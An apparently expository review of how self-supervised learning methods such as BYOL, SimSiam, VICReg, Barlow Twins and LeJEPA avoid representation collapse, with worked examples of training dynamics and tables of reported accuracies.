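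"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL) at first presented averaging the teacher's weights as important for preventing collapse. Chen and He recount that BYOL's accuracy fell to 0.3% without it. But a later version of the paper reported 66.9% without averaging, using a step size ten times as large for the predictor. Averaging is clearly not necessary, since SimSiam has no separate teacher, but it can make training succeed with settings that would otherwise fail.

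### One weight for the encoder and one for the predictor

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analysed these devices in linear networks. In the smallest case, the encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The two views are again x = u + e and x′ = u + e′, a shared signal plus separate noise. Let the signal have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of σ² = 0.25 in each view, which is the same amount of noise as in the one-weight network at the start. The loss is

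½ × average of (pwx − wx′)² = ½w² [(p − 1)² + σ²(p² + 1)]

Training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, at a rate η. If the steps are small, we can describe training by how fast w and p change.

Without stop-gradient, w changes at the rate

−w [(p − 1)² + σ²(p² + 1) + η]

The bracket is always positive, so w shrinks to zero regardless of the predictor, with or without weight decay. With σ² = 0.25, for example, the bracket's lowest value is 0.45 + η, at p = 0.8.

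With stop-gradient, the target wx′ counts as fixed, and the rates become

- for w: w [p(1 − (1 + σ²)p) − η]
- for p: w² (1 − (1 + σ²)p) − ηp

The best predictor of one noisy view from another is p = 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.8, because its input contains noise that the target does not share. If p is positive but below 0.8, the prediction pwx is on average too small for the target, so training raises w to enlarge it. The target grows too, but only when the network recomputes it at the next step. Without stop-gradient, training would also reduce the error by shrinking the target, and this second effect drives w to zero.

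Weight decay gradually removes any difference between w² and p², so the two weights approach the line w = p. On this line, both grow at the relative rate p(1 − 1.25p) and decay at the rate η. The table shows the growth rate before and after subtracting the decay rate.

| w = p | Growth | Net rate with η = 0.1 | Net rate with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.047 | −0.053 | −0.203 |
| 0.11 | 0.095 | −0.005 | −0.155 |
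| 0.12 | 0.102 | +0.002 | −0.148 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | +0.100 | −0.050 |
| 0.683 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.150 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.250 |

With η = 0.1, growth and decay balance at p = 0.117 and p = 0.683, the two solutions of 1.25p² − p + η = 0. Weights that start above 0.117 move to 0.683, and those that start below 0.117 shrink to zero. Growth never exceeds 0.2, so if η = 0.25, decay is stronger at every p and the weights always collapse to zero. The limit on η is 1/(4(1 + σ²)), so it falls as the views get noisier. With a noise variance of 2, for example, the limit would be 0.083, and even η = 0.1 would cause collapse.

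The loss is a poor measure of progress here, because stop-gradient changes the weight updates but not the loss function. At w = p = 0.12, the loss is 0.0074. At the stable point of 0.683, it is 0.109, about 15 times as high. Successful training moves away from the minimum at w = 0.

The same model reproduces the failures that Zhang and colleagues later found. If the predictor is on both sides, the encoder's weight shrinks at a relative rate of p²σ². In the mirror image of SimSiam, it shrinks at a relative rate of 1 + σ² − p, because the encoder is trained to match outputs that the predictor has already shrunk. At p = 0.8, these rates are 0.16 and 0.45, before any weight decay.

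### Starting weights and the speed of the predictor

Random starting weights can have either sign, and the outcome may then depend on how fast the predictor learns. In an example with σ² = 0.25 and no weight decay, w starts at 0.3 and p at −0.5. The predictor's weight p rises towards 0.8, but the encoder's weight w shrinks while p is negative. If both learn at the same speed, w² − p² stays at −0.16, so w reaches zero when p is still at −0.4, and training stops there. If the predictor learns four times as fast, w² − p²/4 stays at 0.0275 instead, so w is still 0.17 when p crosses zero, and both weights grow from there.

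This agrees with the observation that BYOL without an averaged teacher needs a faster predictor, but a predictor can also be too fast. If it learns 100 times as fast as the encoder and starts at zero, it reaches 0.8 while w² rises by only 0.0064. Tian and colleagues tested the extreme case on STL-10, a small set of photographs, by replacing the predictor at every step with the one that best predicted the targets. Accuracy was 40.7%, against about 74% to 75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

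In the simple model, removing weight decay removes the threshold, so every positive start on the line w = p leads to 0.8. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, however, accuracy was about 71% without weight decay and 74.5% with it. They attribute the difference to decay removing the influence of the encoder's starting weights. Without decay, the predictor still reaches the right value of 0.8, but the final size of the encoder's weight depends on where it started.

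### From one weight to many dimensions

A real encoder's embedding has many dimensions. Tian and colleagues show that the equations separate into a pair like the one above for each direction of the embedding, if the predictor stretches and shrinks along the same directions in which the embeddings vary. Some directions may then grow while others collapse. They prove that training aligns the two sets of directions under certain conditions, and they observed this alignment in an 18-layer image network.

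The averaged teacher helps with the alignment. While the encoder grows, the teacher's weights are only a fraction τ of the encoder's, so the predictor has a smaller target at first and grows more slowly. The effect was large when Tian and colleagues restricted the predictor to symmetric matrices, as their theory assumes: accuracy on STL-10 was 75.1% with the averaged teacher and 36.6% without it. The teacher made little difference with an unrestricted linear predictor, which reached 74.5% with it and 72.9% without it. As the theory predicts, raising the predictor's step size also made the symmetric version work without a teacher.

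An averaged teacher keeps the directions aligned, but weak directions collapse more easily because the teacher lags behind the student. With τ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the starting weight needed to avoid collapse in the one-weight model rises from 0.117 to 0.170.

Tian and colleagues turned the analysis into a method, DirectPred, which does not train the predictor at all. DirectPred keeps a running estimate of how much the embeddings vary in each direction, where sⱼ is the variation along direction j. It then sets the predictor's strength along that direction to

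pⱼ = √sⱼ + ε × (largest s)

where ε is a small constant. Since sⱼ corresponds to w² in the one-weight model, the square root puts the predictor on the line w = p from the start, and the added constant lifts weak directions away from zero. ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Predictor in BYOL | 60 passes | 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| Linear, trained | 59.4 | 69.9 |
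| Linear, set by DirectPred | 64.4 | 72.4 |

DirectPred closes nearly all of the gap between the linear predictor and the two-layer one. A further test on STL-10 supports the idea of a threshold. When Tian and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from every sⱼ before taking the square root, which set the predictor to zero in the weakest directions, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 46.6% and varied widely between runs. When they set the predictor this way only every second step, with an ordinary training step in between, accuracy recovered to 75.0%.

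The theory assumes that the networks are linear and that both the data and the noise in the views have equal variance in every direction. It also omits the scaling of embeddings to unit length that BYOL and SimSiam use. Embeddings scaled this way can collapse only by all pointing in the same direction, not by shrinking to zero. The exact thresholds therefore do not carry over to real networks, but the success of DirectPred is good evidence that the theory's account of the predictor still applies to them.

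### Alternating targets and the average embedding

Chen and He had proposed a different explanation, in which each image has its own target vector and training in effect alternates between two stages. One stage trains the network to match the targets, and the other resets each target to the network's average output over many views of the image. On this reading, stop-gradient separates the two stages, and the predictor helps by estimating the average over views, which would take a lot of computation to calculate directly. In a supporting experiment, they used a running average of each image's past embeddings as its target, and training avoided collapse without a predictor. They acknowledged that the hypothesis did not fully explain why collapse is avoided.

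Zhang and colleagues reject the claim that SimSiam's predictor stands in for an average over augmented views. In the proposed scheme, the average belongs on the target side, but SimSiam puts the predictor on the other side, and training collapses if the predictor is moved to the target side. They also computed the average directly with the current network, using 10 or 25 views of each image. Both versions collapsed, while a running average reached 46.6% accuracy. The running average therefore probably avoided collapse because it included outputs from older weights, as an averaged teacher does, and not because it averaged over views.

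Their own account splits each embedding, scaled to length one, into the average over the batch and a remainder specific to the image. In a collapse, the average has length one and the remainder is zero. SimSiam pushes the predictor's output for one view towards the other view's embedding. The arrangement with a predictor on both sides, which collapses, pushes it towards the other view's predictor output. The difference between these two pushes must therefore be what prevents collapse. Zhang and colleagues split this difference into its batch average and its remainder, and trained with each part alone:

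| Part of the difference kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Batch average only | 48.08 |
| Remainder only | 66.15 |
| Both | 66.62 |

They found that the batch average counteracts the component that all embeddings share. They attribute the remainder's effect to lower correlation between the embedding's dimensions, though the evidence for this is less direct. Even a predictor that only adds one trainable vector to every embedding avoided collapse, reaching 49.8% accuracy. That vector ended up almost parallel to the average embedding (cosine similarity 0.99). The predictor then supplies the shared component, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to produce it.

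Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024), in *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, extend the first half of this account to many methods, proposing that all of these methods keep the average embedding close to zero. For SimSiam, they assume that the predictor has almost perfectly learned to map the previous step's embeddings to that step's targets. The loss then roughly measures how far the average embedding has moved since that step. The average embedding starts near zero in a randomly initialized network, so penalizing its movement keeps it small. In BYOL, the teacher changes so slowly that its average embedding can't grow quickly either.

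A small average is necessary for healthy embeddings of this kind but not sufficient, because embeddings that take only two opposite values also average zero. Zhang and colleagues' experiments pose a further difficulty, because the remainder alone worked almost as well as the full method despite having no direct effect on the average. Jha and colleagues also rely on a nearly perfect predictor, whereas Tian and colleagues found that using the best possible predictor at every step performed poorly.

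### A missing comparison between images

Two views of the same image share information that views of different images do not, and one can train a network to preserve as much of it as possible. Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, take this as their starting point. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is hard to compute directly, so they use a lower bound, which for cosine similarity is

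average of cos over matching pairs − log(average of e^cos over mismatched pairs)

A constant embedding has a cosine of 1 for every pair, so the bound is 1 − log e = 0. If matching pairs have a cosine of 1 and mismatched pairs a cosine of 0, the bound is 1. The second part of the expression, a kind of spread term, therefore penalizes collapse. SimSiam's loss contains only the first part.

Sabby and colleagues argue that stop-gradient improves the two branches in turn, each with the other fixed, and that the predictor stands in for the missing second part of the full loss. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the embeddings collapsed when two separate encoders were trained in turn on the first part alone. Adding predictors prevented this, even though the second part was still missing. SimSiam without a predictor also collapsed, but when trained on the full loss it reached 88.4%, close to the 89.7% of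 ordinary SimSiam.

These experiments weaken the idea that alternating updates alone prevent collapse. They also show that a predictor and an explicit comparison between images can replace one another, but not that the predictor approximates that comparison, which SimSiam never computes. The proof that alternating updates improve the bound needs conditions that Sabby and colleagues describe as idealized and that deep networks do not meet in general. Higher estimated mutual information did not reliably mean better embeddings. Among the methods that alternate updates, the one with the highest estimate was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than SimSiam, BYOL and MoCo-v3.

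### Stop-gradient when some examples conflict

In the minimal model of Yao and colleagues, classes merge if a fraction r of the examples belongs to all of them. They also added a linear predictor, a matrix W, and compared training with and without stop-gradient. Without stop-gradient, the predictor did not help. They prove that, for any r above zero, the classes must still coincide wherever training converges.

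With stop-gradient, the label embeddings vᵢ at rest satisfy

W²vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄

where v̄ is their average. There are two kinds of direction that satisfy this equation. If applying W twice leaves a direction unchanged, all classes must have the same value along it. If applying W twice multiplies the direction by 1 − r, the classes can stay apart, provided that they average zero along it. With 5% of conflicting examples, the predictor must shrink such a direction by a factor of √0.95, or about 0.975. As in the one-weight model, then, a healthy solution needs a predictor that shrinks the embeddings slightly, and the amount reflects how much of the disagreement is impossible to remove.

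The prediction held in simulations, where the values for W² gathered near 1 and 1 − r. Some were also close to zero, meaning the embeddings had lost those dimensions. When Yao and colleagues trained a real network on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and then declined without stop-gradient but stayed high with it. They followed a single run for 200 passes over the data. With stop-gradient, the network can settle with the classes separate, but they caution that the randomness of training can still occasionally cause collapse, especially in very long runs.

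### Choosing which view to move

SimSiam uses each view of an image once as the fixed target and once as the view whose embedding is moved towards the target. In *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, Lee and Lee (2023) use a second image to choose between these roles. They pair up the images in a batch, compute two embeddings for each image and, within each pair, find the two embeddings from different images that are closest together. Training moves each of these towards the other embedding of the same image, which serves as a fixed target.

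For example, suppose embeddings are points on a line, with two views of one image at 1 and 3 and two views of another at 4 and 7. The closest embeddings from different images are 3 and 4. Moving 3 towards 1 and 4 towards 7 brings each image's views together and pushes the two images apart. Moving 1 towards 3 and 7 towards 4 instead would bring the images closer to each other.

The loss has no term that compares different images, but the choice of targets has a similar effect. Choosing targets this way raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet from 67.9% to 69.4% for SimSiam and from 69.9% to 71.1% for BYOL. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.4% for SimSiam and from 88.0% to 90.3% for BYOL. Neither method collapsed when Lee and Lee removed the predictor, although accuracy was lower than with one. The rule assumes that the paired images should be far apart, but some random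 pairs will show the same kind of object.

A constant output is still a solution under this rule. If all four embeddings coincide, every choice of targets gives the same loss, and nothing pushes the images apart. Whether training ends there depends on the other settings. When Lee and Lee deliberately chose the wrong targets each time on CIFAR-10, SimSiam collapsed and its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. BYOL, which in their set-up differed only in its averaged teacher, did not collapse.

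## Terms that force embeddings to spread out

A method can treat the two views of an image alike and add a spread term that rewards embeddings for differing across a batch. Any sensible spread term heavily penalizes complete collapse. Dimensional collapse, in which embeddings use only a few of the available dimensions, is harder to prevent because the loss may barely change when embeddings stop using some of them.

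### Counting the dimensions in use

Take d perpendicular directions along which the embeddings are uncorrelated, and let v₁, …, v_d be the variances along them. The participation ratio is

(v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

The participation ratio for four dimensions with variances (1, 1, 1, 1) is 16/4 = 4. With variances (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it is 16/13.72, or about 1.2, although the total variance is the same. The embeddings in the previous section that took only two opposite values have a participation ratio of 1, even though they passed a check on the standard deviation of each coordinate. The ratio ignores scale, so shrinking every embedding a thousandfold leaves it unchanged, and detecting complete collapse requires a separate check on the total variance.

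In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) use a related measure called effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the variance shares. It is 1.4 for the uneven example because small variances count for more.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, identified two causes of dimensional collapse in methods that push the embeddings of different images apart. The first is strong augmentation. If altering an image changes a feature more than that feature varies between images, pulling altered versions of the same image together outweighs pushing different images apart, and the network drops the feature. The second is that gradient descent in networks with several layers tends to favour solutions that use few dimensions.

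The measured amount of collapse also depends on where in the network one measures it. Most of these methods compute the loss on the output of a projector, a small network placed on top of the encoder during training and discarded afterwards. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports varying degrees of dimensional collapse after the projector but none before it, so a low participation ratio in the projector's output does not prove that the encoder has lost the same dimensions. Even so, the *Cookbook* cites work in which measures of this kind predicted accuracy on later tasks well.

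### Pushing other images away

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two views of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A batch of N images gives 2N embeddings. For an embedding zᵢ whose partner is zⱼ, the loss is

−log [exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)]

The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 embeddings, including the partner. The fixed temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar embeddings. The loss is low if the partner is much more similar to zᵢ than anything else in the batch. The remaining embeddings serve as negatives, and the loss pushes those most similar to zᵢ away most strongly.

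If a network gives every image the same embedding, every cosine similarity is 1 and the SimCLR loss is log(2N − 1), which is 6.24 for a batch of N = 256 images. With temperature τ = 0.1 and 64 dimensions, the loss falls to about 0.05 if the two views of each image have the same embedding and different images point in random directions. SimCLR therefore heavily penalizes complete collapse. But restricting the random directions to 32 of the 64 dimensions raises the loss only to about 0.10, because random directions in 32 dimensions are already close to perpendicular.

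Using the rest of the batch as negatives assumes that the other images show different kinds of object. A batch of 4,096 images drawn evenly from 1,000 classes contains about four others from the same class as any given image, which does little harm. Assran and colleagues broke this assumption by filling each SimCLR batch with images from only eight classes, so each class made up an eighth of the batch. Every image still appeared equally often over training, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 percentage points.

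VICReg, which has no pairwise negatives but measures spread over the batch, lost 17.7 points when each batch contained two classes. MAE and data2vec, which don't measure spread over the batch, lost 0.1 and 0.8 points. The damage therefore seems to come from measuring spread over an unrepresentative batch, not specifically from negatives. This is partly because methods that measure spread over the batch favour equal-sized clusters.

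### Giving each dimension its own content

*Barlow Twins* (2021) compares dimensions instead of images. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch, between dimension i of the first view's embedding and dimension j of the second view's. The loss, which *BarlowRL* (2023) restates for use in reinforcement learning, is

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j, and λ sets its weight. The first sum rewards each dimension for agreeing between views. Because a correlation divides by the spread, shrinking the embeddings gains nothing, as with Becker and Hinton's measure. If the outputs are nearly constant and their remaining variation is noise that the views do not share, each Cᵢᵢ is close to zero and the first sum is close to d.

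The second sum penalizes dimensional collapse. If all 64 dimensions repeat one feature, every correlation is 1. The first sum is then zero, but the second adds 64 × 63 × λ, which is about 20 for a typical λ of 0.005.

Uncorrelated dimensions can still be redundant. Suppose two dimensions a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and a third is their product. All three pairs are uncorrelated, but a and b determine the third dimension.

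Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalize low variance directly. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes out the three terms:

- agreement: the average squared distance between the two embeddings of an image
- variance: the average over dimensions of max(0, 1 − standard deviation)
- covariance: the sum of the squared covariances between different dimensions, divided by d

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out that in VICReg, only the agreement term compares the two views. The variance and covariance terms apply to each view separately, whereas Barlow Twins measures both agreement and redundancy between views. VICReg's variance term prevents complete collapse, but the covariance term is also needed to stop all dimensions from repeating one feature.

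Using the standard deviation instead of the variance makes a practical difference. In a network with a single weight w, the standard deviation of the output is proportional to w, so the variance term pushes w upwards with the same force however small w becomes. A penalty on the variance itself would push with a force proportional to w and would weaken just when collapse was near. (At exactly w = 0 the network gets no push from either version.)

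Take the one-weight network with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25 in each view. The agreement term is 0.5w², and adding VICReg's variance term for both views gives

0.5w² + 2μ × max(0, 1 − 1.118w)

where μ is the weight of the variance term. For any μ of at least 0.4, w settles at 0.894, where the output has a standard deviation of exactly 1.

Using the variance and covariance terms together assumes that embeddings should have equal variance in all directions. The variance term does not penalize a standard deviation above 1, but the agreement term shrinks it, so in practice the target is the same variance everywhere. In most data, a few features vary a lot and many vary slightly, so the network must rescale them all to the same variance.

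A second assumption is that the batch is large enough to measure spread. Even uncorrelated dimensions have small chance correlations in a finite batch. With unit variances, these correlations add about (d − 1)/(N − 1) to VICReg's covariance term, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the batch size. For a batch of 256, this is 0.25 with 64 dimensions but 4.0 with 1,024. When the batch has no more images than the embedding has dimensions, the measured variance cannot be equal in every direction.

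### When the spread term is too strong

Suppose the two views of the one-weight network share no signal at all, so each input is pure noise with a variance of 0.25. The squared difference between the views still averages 0.5, and the loss becomes

0.5w² + 2μ × max(0, 1 − 0.5w)

The best weight is w = μ for μ up to 2, and w = 2 for larger values. When μ is 2 or more, the output has a standard deviation of 1, as in the healthy network, but contains nothing the two views share. The variance term therefore cannot distinguish a spread-out signal from amplified noise. Only the agreement term can, and here a large μ outweighs it.

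Assran and colleagues consider a simplified VICReg loss in which one term measures how far the embeddings' covariance matrix is from the identity matrix. They note that if this term far outweighs the agreement term, a deep network can learn a "degenerate whitening", in which the embedding dimensions have equal variance and are uncorrelated but keep no information about the input. They credit this result to earlier work by Balestriero and LeCun.

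Embeddings can agree perfectly across views and be evenly spread without being useful. A network with enough capacity could memorize one random vector for each training image and return it for every view of that image. Two photographs of the same cat would then be no closer together than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. Real networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, and the methods depend on this tendency to produce useful embeddings.

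### A Gaussian target

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) wanted to replace these penalties with a single target derived from theory. They argue that the embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions with equal variance in every direction. The JEPA in the title stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts the embedding of one view from that of another.

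One argument for spreading embeddings out evenly is that we don't know what they will later be used for. Suppose someone fits a linear classifier to them by least squares. The total variance of its fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/vᵢ, where vᵢ is the embeddings' variance in direction i. This sum is 4 for variances of (1, 1, 1, 1) but 30.3 for (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so in the second case the weights depend far more on which training examples happened to be available.

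Uneven variances also increase the worst-case bias if the classifier uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Ridge regression multiplies the weight along a direction by v/(v + r), where v is the variance along that direction and r is the strength of the penalty. With r = 0.1, it recovers only half the true weight along a direction with a variance of 0.1, compared with 91% at a variance of 1. Balestriero and LeCun prove a related result for classifiers based on nearest neighbours or weighted averages of nearby examples. At a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimizes the bias or an upper bound on it, to leading order.

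Equal variances are best only in the worst case over all possible tasks. In the same ridge example, ridge regression recovers 97% of the weight for a task that depends on the direction with a variance of 3.7, so uneven variances are better for that task. The least-squares result also applies to the weights, not the predictions. A weight along a low-variance direction is uncertain, but it multiplies small values, and the average variance of the predictions on the training inputs is the same for both sets of variances.

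LeJEPA enforces its target with SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization. At every training step, it draws random directions, called slices, and projects the batch onto each one. If the embeddings are isotropic Gaussian, each set of projected values x₁, …, x_N should look like a sample from the standard bell curve. SIGReg measures the discrepancy on each slice by the Epps–Pulley statistic,

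N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, with φ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(itxₙ)

and averages it over the slices. The function φ is the characteristic function of the projected values. It determines their distribution completely, and for a standard bell curve it equals e^(−t²/2). The weight w(t) keeps the integral finite. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution whose projections match the target in every direction must equal the target.

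LeJEPA's full loss is λ times SIGReg plus (1 − λ) times the average squared distance between each view's embedding and the mean embedding of the image's larger crops. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05 and 1,024 slices. LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient, averaged teacher or predictor.

Balestriero and LeCun also show that VICReg is nearly a special case of SIGReg. If each slice checks only that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, SIGReg has the same target as VICReg when there are many slices. They advise against this version because a mean and a variance do not determine a distribution. For example, if one coordinate follows a standard normal distribution and a second equals the first with a random sign, the points form an X. Both coordinates have a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms do not penalize this arrangement. A slice along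 one arm of the X gives exactly zero for half the points, which the Epps–Pulley statistic detects.

The following table compares the penalties for a batch of 256 images and 64 dimensions when the views of each image agree exactly. The SimCLR column uses τ = 0.1, the Barlow Twins column uses λ = 0.005, and the SIGReg column uses the weights in LeJEPA's published code. The values are approximate and can be compared only within a column.

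| Embeddings | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | VICReg variance | VICReg covariance | SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | 6.24 | Undefined | 0.99 | 0 | 105 |
| Two opposite values | 5.54 | 20 | 0 | 63 | 94 |
| Gaussian in 32 dimensions | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian in all 64 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

Each method strongly penalizes the extreme cases in the first two rows, although VICReg needs both of its terms to do so. The last two rows differ only slightly in every column.

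### LeJEPA's results

LeJEPA did not collapse completely in any setting that Balestriero and LeCun tested. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. About 50 smaller networks from eight families, trained on a ten-class subset, all reached between 91.5% and 95%. With a large transformer on the full data set, accuracy was 72.2% at a batch size of 128 and between 74.1% and 74.7% at 256, 512 and 1,024.

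Unlike in many earlier methods, the training loss also helped predict later accuracy. Across many runs, the two had a rank correlation of about 0.85, and adjusting the loss for λ raised this to nearly 0.99.

These results support the claim that a spread term can replace the asymmetric devices described in the previous section. They are weaker evidence for the Gaussian target itself, because a network can avoid collapse and learn useful features without reaching that target.

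### Batches that pass the Gaussian test

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) examined whether SIGReg can detect when embeddings fail to match its target, an isotropic Gaussian. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions and confined each batch to a random r-dimensional subspace. They then used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg while keeping the embeddings in that subspace. They also drew 1,000 batches from an isotropic Gaussian and counted a constructed batch as accepted if its SIGReg value was below the 95th percentile of the values for the Gaussian batches.

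In 64 dimensions, SIGReg accepted every batch of rank 48, and these batches had lower SIGReg values than any of the 1,000 true samples. It also accepted 90% of the batches of rank 32, which left half the dimensions empty. In 256 dimensions, it accepted a batch in which 75% of the dimensions had collapsed. Using more slices did not help, but a batch of 1,024 was large enough for SIGReg to reject rank 48 in 64 dimensions.

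They explain this by looking at a single slice. If the total variance is d and is spread evenly over r of the d dimensions, the variance of the projected values differs from one slice to another. The size of these differences, measured as a variance, is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For d = 64 and r = 48, this is 0.0101. But even on a true Gaussian batch, the measured variance along a slice fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about 2/N, or 0.0078 at N = 256. These values are close enough that the missing dimensions are hard to distinguish from chance. At N = 1,024, chance contributes only 0.002. Using more slices does not help because neither value depends on the number of slices. For a fixed share of missing dimensions, the variance they cause also shrinks as d grows, which makes large embeddings harder to check.

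Repeated images are another weak spot. If one image appears twice in a batch of 256, SIGReg rises by only 0.8% on average.

The constructed batches are a severe test, since Das and Chaudhari optimized them to fool the statistic. Training averages over thousands of batches, and by their own formula, the expected value of SIGReg is lower for isotropic embeddings than for low-rank Gaussian ones. SIGReg therefore still pushes embeddings toward isotropy on average, but the push may be too weak to overcome the agreement term.

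Measurements on trained networks fit this reading. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs, 64-dimensional embeddings trained with SIGReg had a participation ratio of 22.6 after 40 passes over the data and 40.0 after 200. The later value is well short of 64 but far from a severe collapse. The measured ratio also depends on batch size. A sample of 256 points from a 64-dimensional isotropic Gaussian has a ratio of only about 51, so a ratio of 48 in a single batch of that size looks almost normal.

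### Length and direction

Das and Chaudhari's other objection is that the Gaussian target conflicts with agreement between views. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image i have the same length ρᵢ, the agreement term is proportional to

Σ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of the image's views disagree. Suppose a clear image has D = 1, an ambiguous one has D = 3, and the available lengths are 7 and 9. Giving the longer embedding to the clear image costs 81 × 1 + 49 × 3 = 228, while giving it to the ambiguous image costs 49 × 1 + 81 × 3 = 292. Swapping the lengths does not change their overall distribution, so training should give ambiguous images the shorter embeddings.

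Embeddings of ambiguous images also tend to lie in particular directions, between the centres of two classes. Their length therefore depends on their direction, so the embeddings cannot be exactly isotropic Gaussian. In encoders trained with LeJEPA, Das and Chaudhari found on three data sets that embeddings were shorter on average the further their direction was from the centre of their class.

Because the two terms conflict, their relative weight, λ, matters. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing λ shifted LeJEPA's accuracy by up to 7.7 points. Balestriero and LeCun had described performance as stable across values of λ, but that may depend on the network and other settings.

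As a replacement, Das and Chaudhari propose PolarReg, which keeps the Gaussian's distributions of length and direction but allows the two to depend on each other. It sorts the lengths in a batch and compares each with the length expected at that rank in a Gaussian sample. For directions, it averages the embeddings of each image's views, sorts the cosines between every pair of images, and compares them with the sorted cosines of random directions.

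Missing dimensions show up more clearly in the pairwise cosines than in random slices. Random directions in 64 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/64 = 0.0156, and this average fluctuates by only about 0.0001 at a batch size of 256. If the embeddings occupy only 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170 however they are arranged, which exceeds 0.0156 by more than ten times the usual fluctuation. The direction penalty rejected every low-rank batch that SIGReg had accepted.

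PolarReg uses both comparisons to compute a target embedding for each view, then moves the view's embedding towards it. It applies stop-gradient to this target, which makes the step sizes easier to set. The targets are spread out, which prevents collapse without relying on stop-gradient as SimSiam does.

On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9%. A simpler version of PolarReg, which adds the penalties directly to the loss, reached 80.0% when it also enforced independence between length and direction, and 81.0% when it did not. The final version reached 82.4%. The 80.0% and 81.0% runs differ only in whether they enforce independence, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence for the second objection.

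The next table shows percentage accuracy on the full ImageNet after 100 and 400 passes over the data. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers of two sizes. VISReg is a variant of LeJEPA that measures each slice differently, and DINO and iBOT are older methods with averaged teachers.

| Method | Encoder | 100 passes | 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ViT-B | 72.1 | – |
| VISReg | ViT-B | – | 75.7 |
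| PolarReg | ViT-B | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| DINO | ViT-B | – | 78.2 |
| iBOT | ViT-B | – | 79.8 |
| LeJEPA | ViT-L | 75.6 | – |
| VISReg | ViT-L | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 77.2 | 78.8 |

The larger PolarReg encoder matched VISReg's final accuracy after 86 passes instead of 400. All PolarReg runs used the same two step sizes, so the gain does not come from tuning them for each data set. But the older methods with averaged teachers are more accurate at the same encoder size, and iBOT's ViT-B beats even PolarReg's larger ViT-L. Although spread terms are simpler and easier to analyse, the results in the table don't suggest that they produce better features.

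PolarReg largely keeps the goal of equal variance, although the paper's title suggests that this goal is wrong. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions of embeddings in d dimensions follow their targets, the mean squared value along every direction is within 2/√d of 1, which means between 0.75 and 1.25 for 64 dimensions. On Tiny-ImageNet-200, the simpler version had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 from the 40th pass onwards, so its embeddings were closer to isotropic than those of SIGReg. The experiments are therefore evidence against making length independent of direction, but they do not test whether some directions should have much more variance than others.

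### Well-spread embeddings that ignore the context

Even a perfect test of the overall distribution would leave open what the embeddings vary with. Dinh and Vo raise this point about networks that hide part of a text and predict the hidden part's embedding from the visible context. The covariance of the target embeddings splits into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within a context + covariance of the context averages

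SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, but not how much of their variance comes from the context. Suppose that, in each dimension, the context accounts for 1% of the variance and unrelated Gaussian noise for 99%. The embeddings can match SIGReg's isotropic target almost exactly even though the context reveals almost nothing about them. Dinh and Vo prove that as the context's contribution shrinks to zero, the covariance of the embeddings still approaches that of the target, while the information shared between context and embedding vanishes.

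This result applies only to the penalty. A full training loss also contains a prediction error, and if the total variance is fixed, reducing that error means increasing the share of variance that the context explains. That share is limited because the same text can continue in different ways. "She ordered a cup of" may continue with "tea" or "coffee", and a network that minimizes squared error predicts the average of the two embeddings, which may not match any word. SIGReg discourages the network from merging the two embeddings but gives it no way to predict both.

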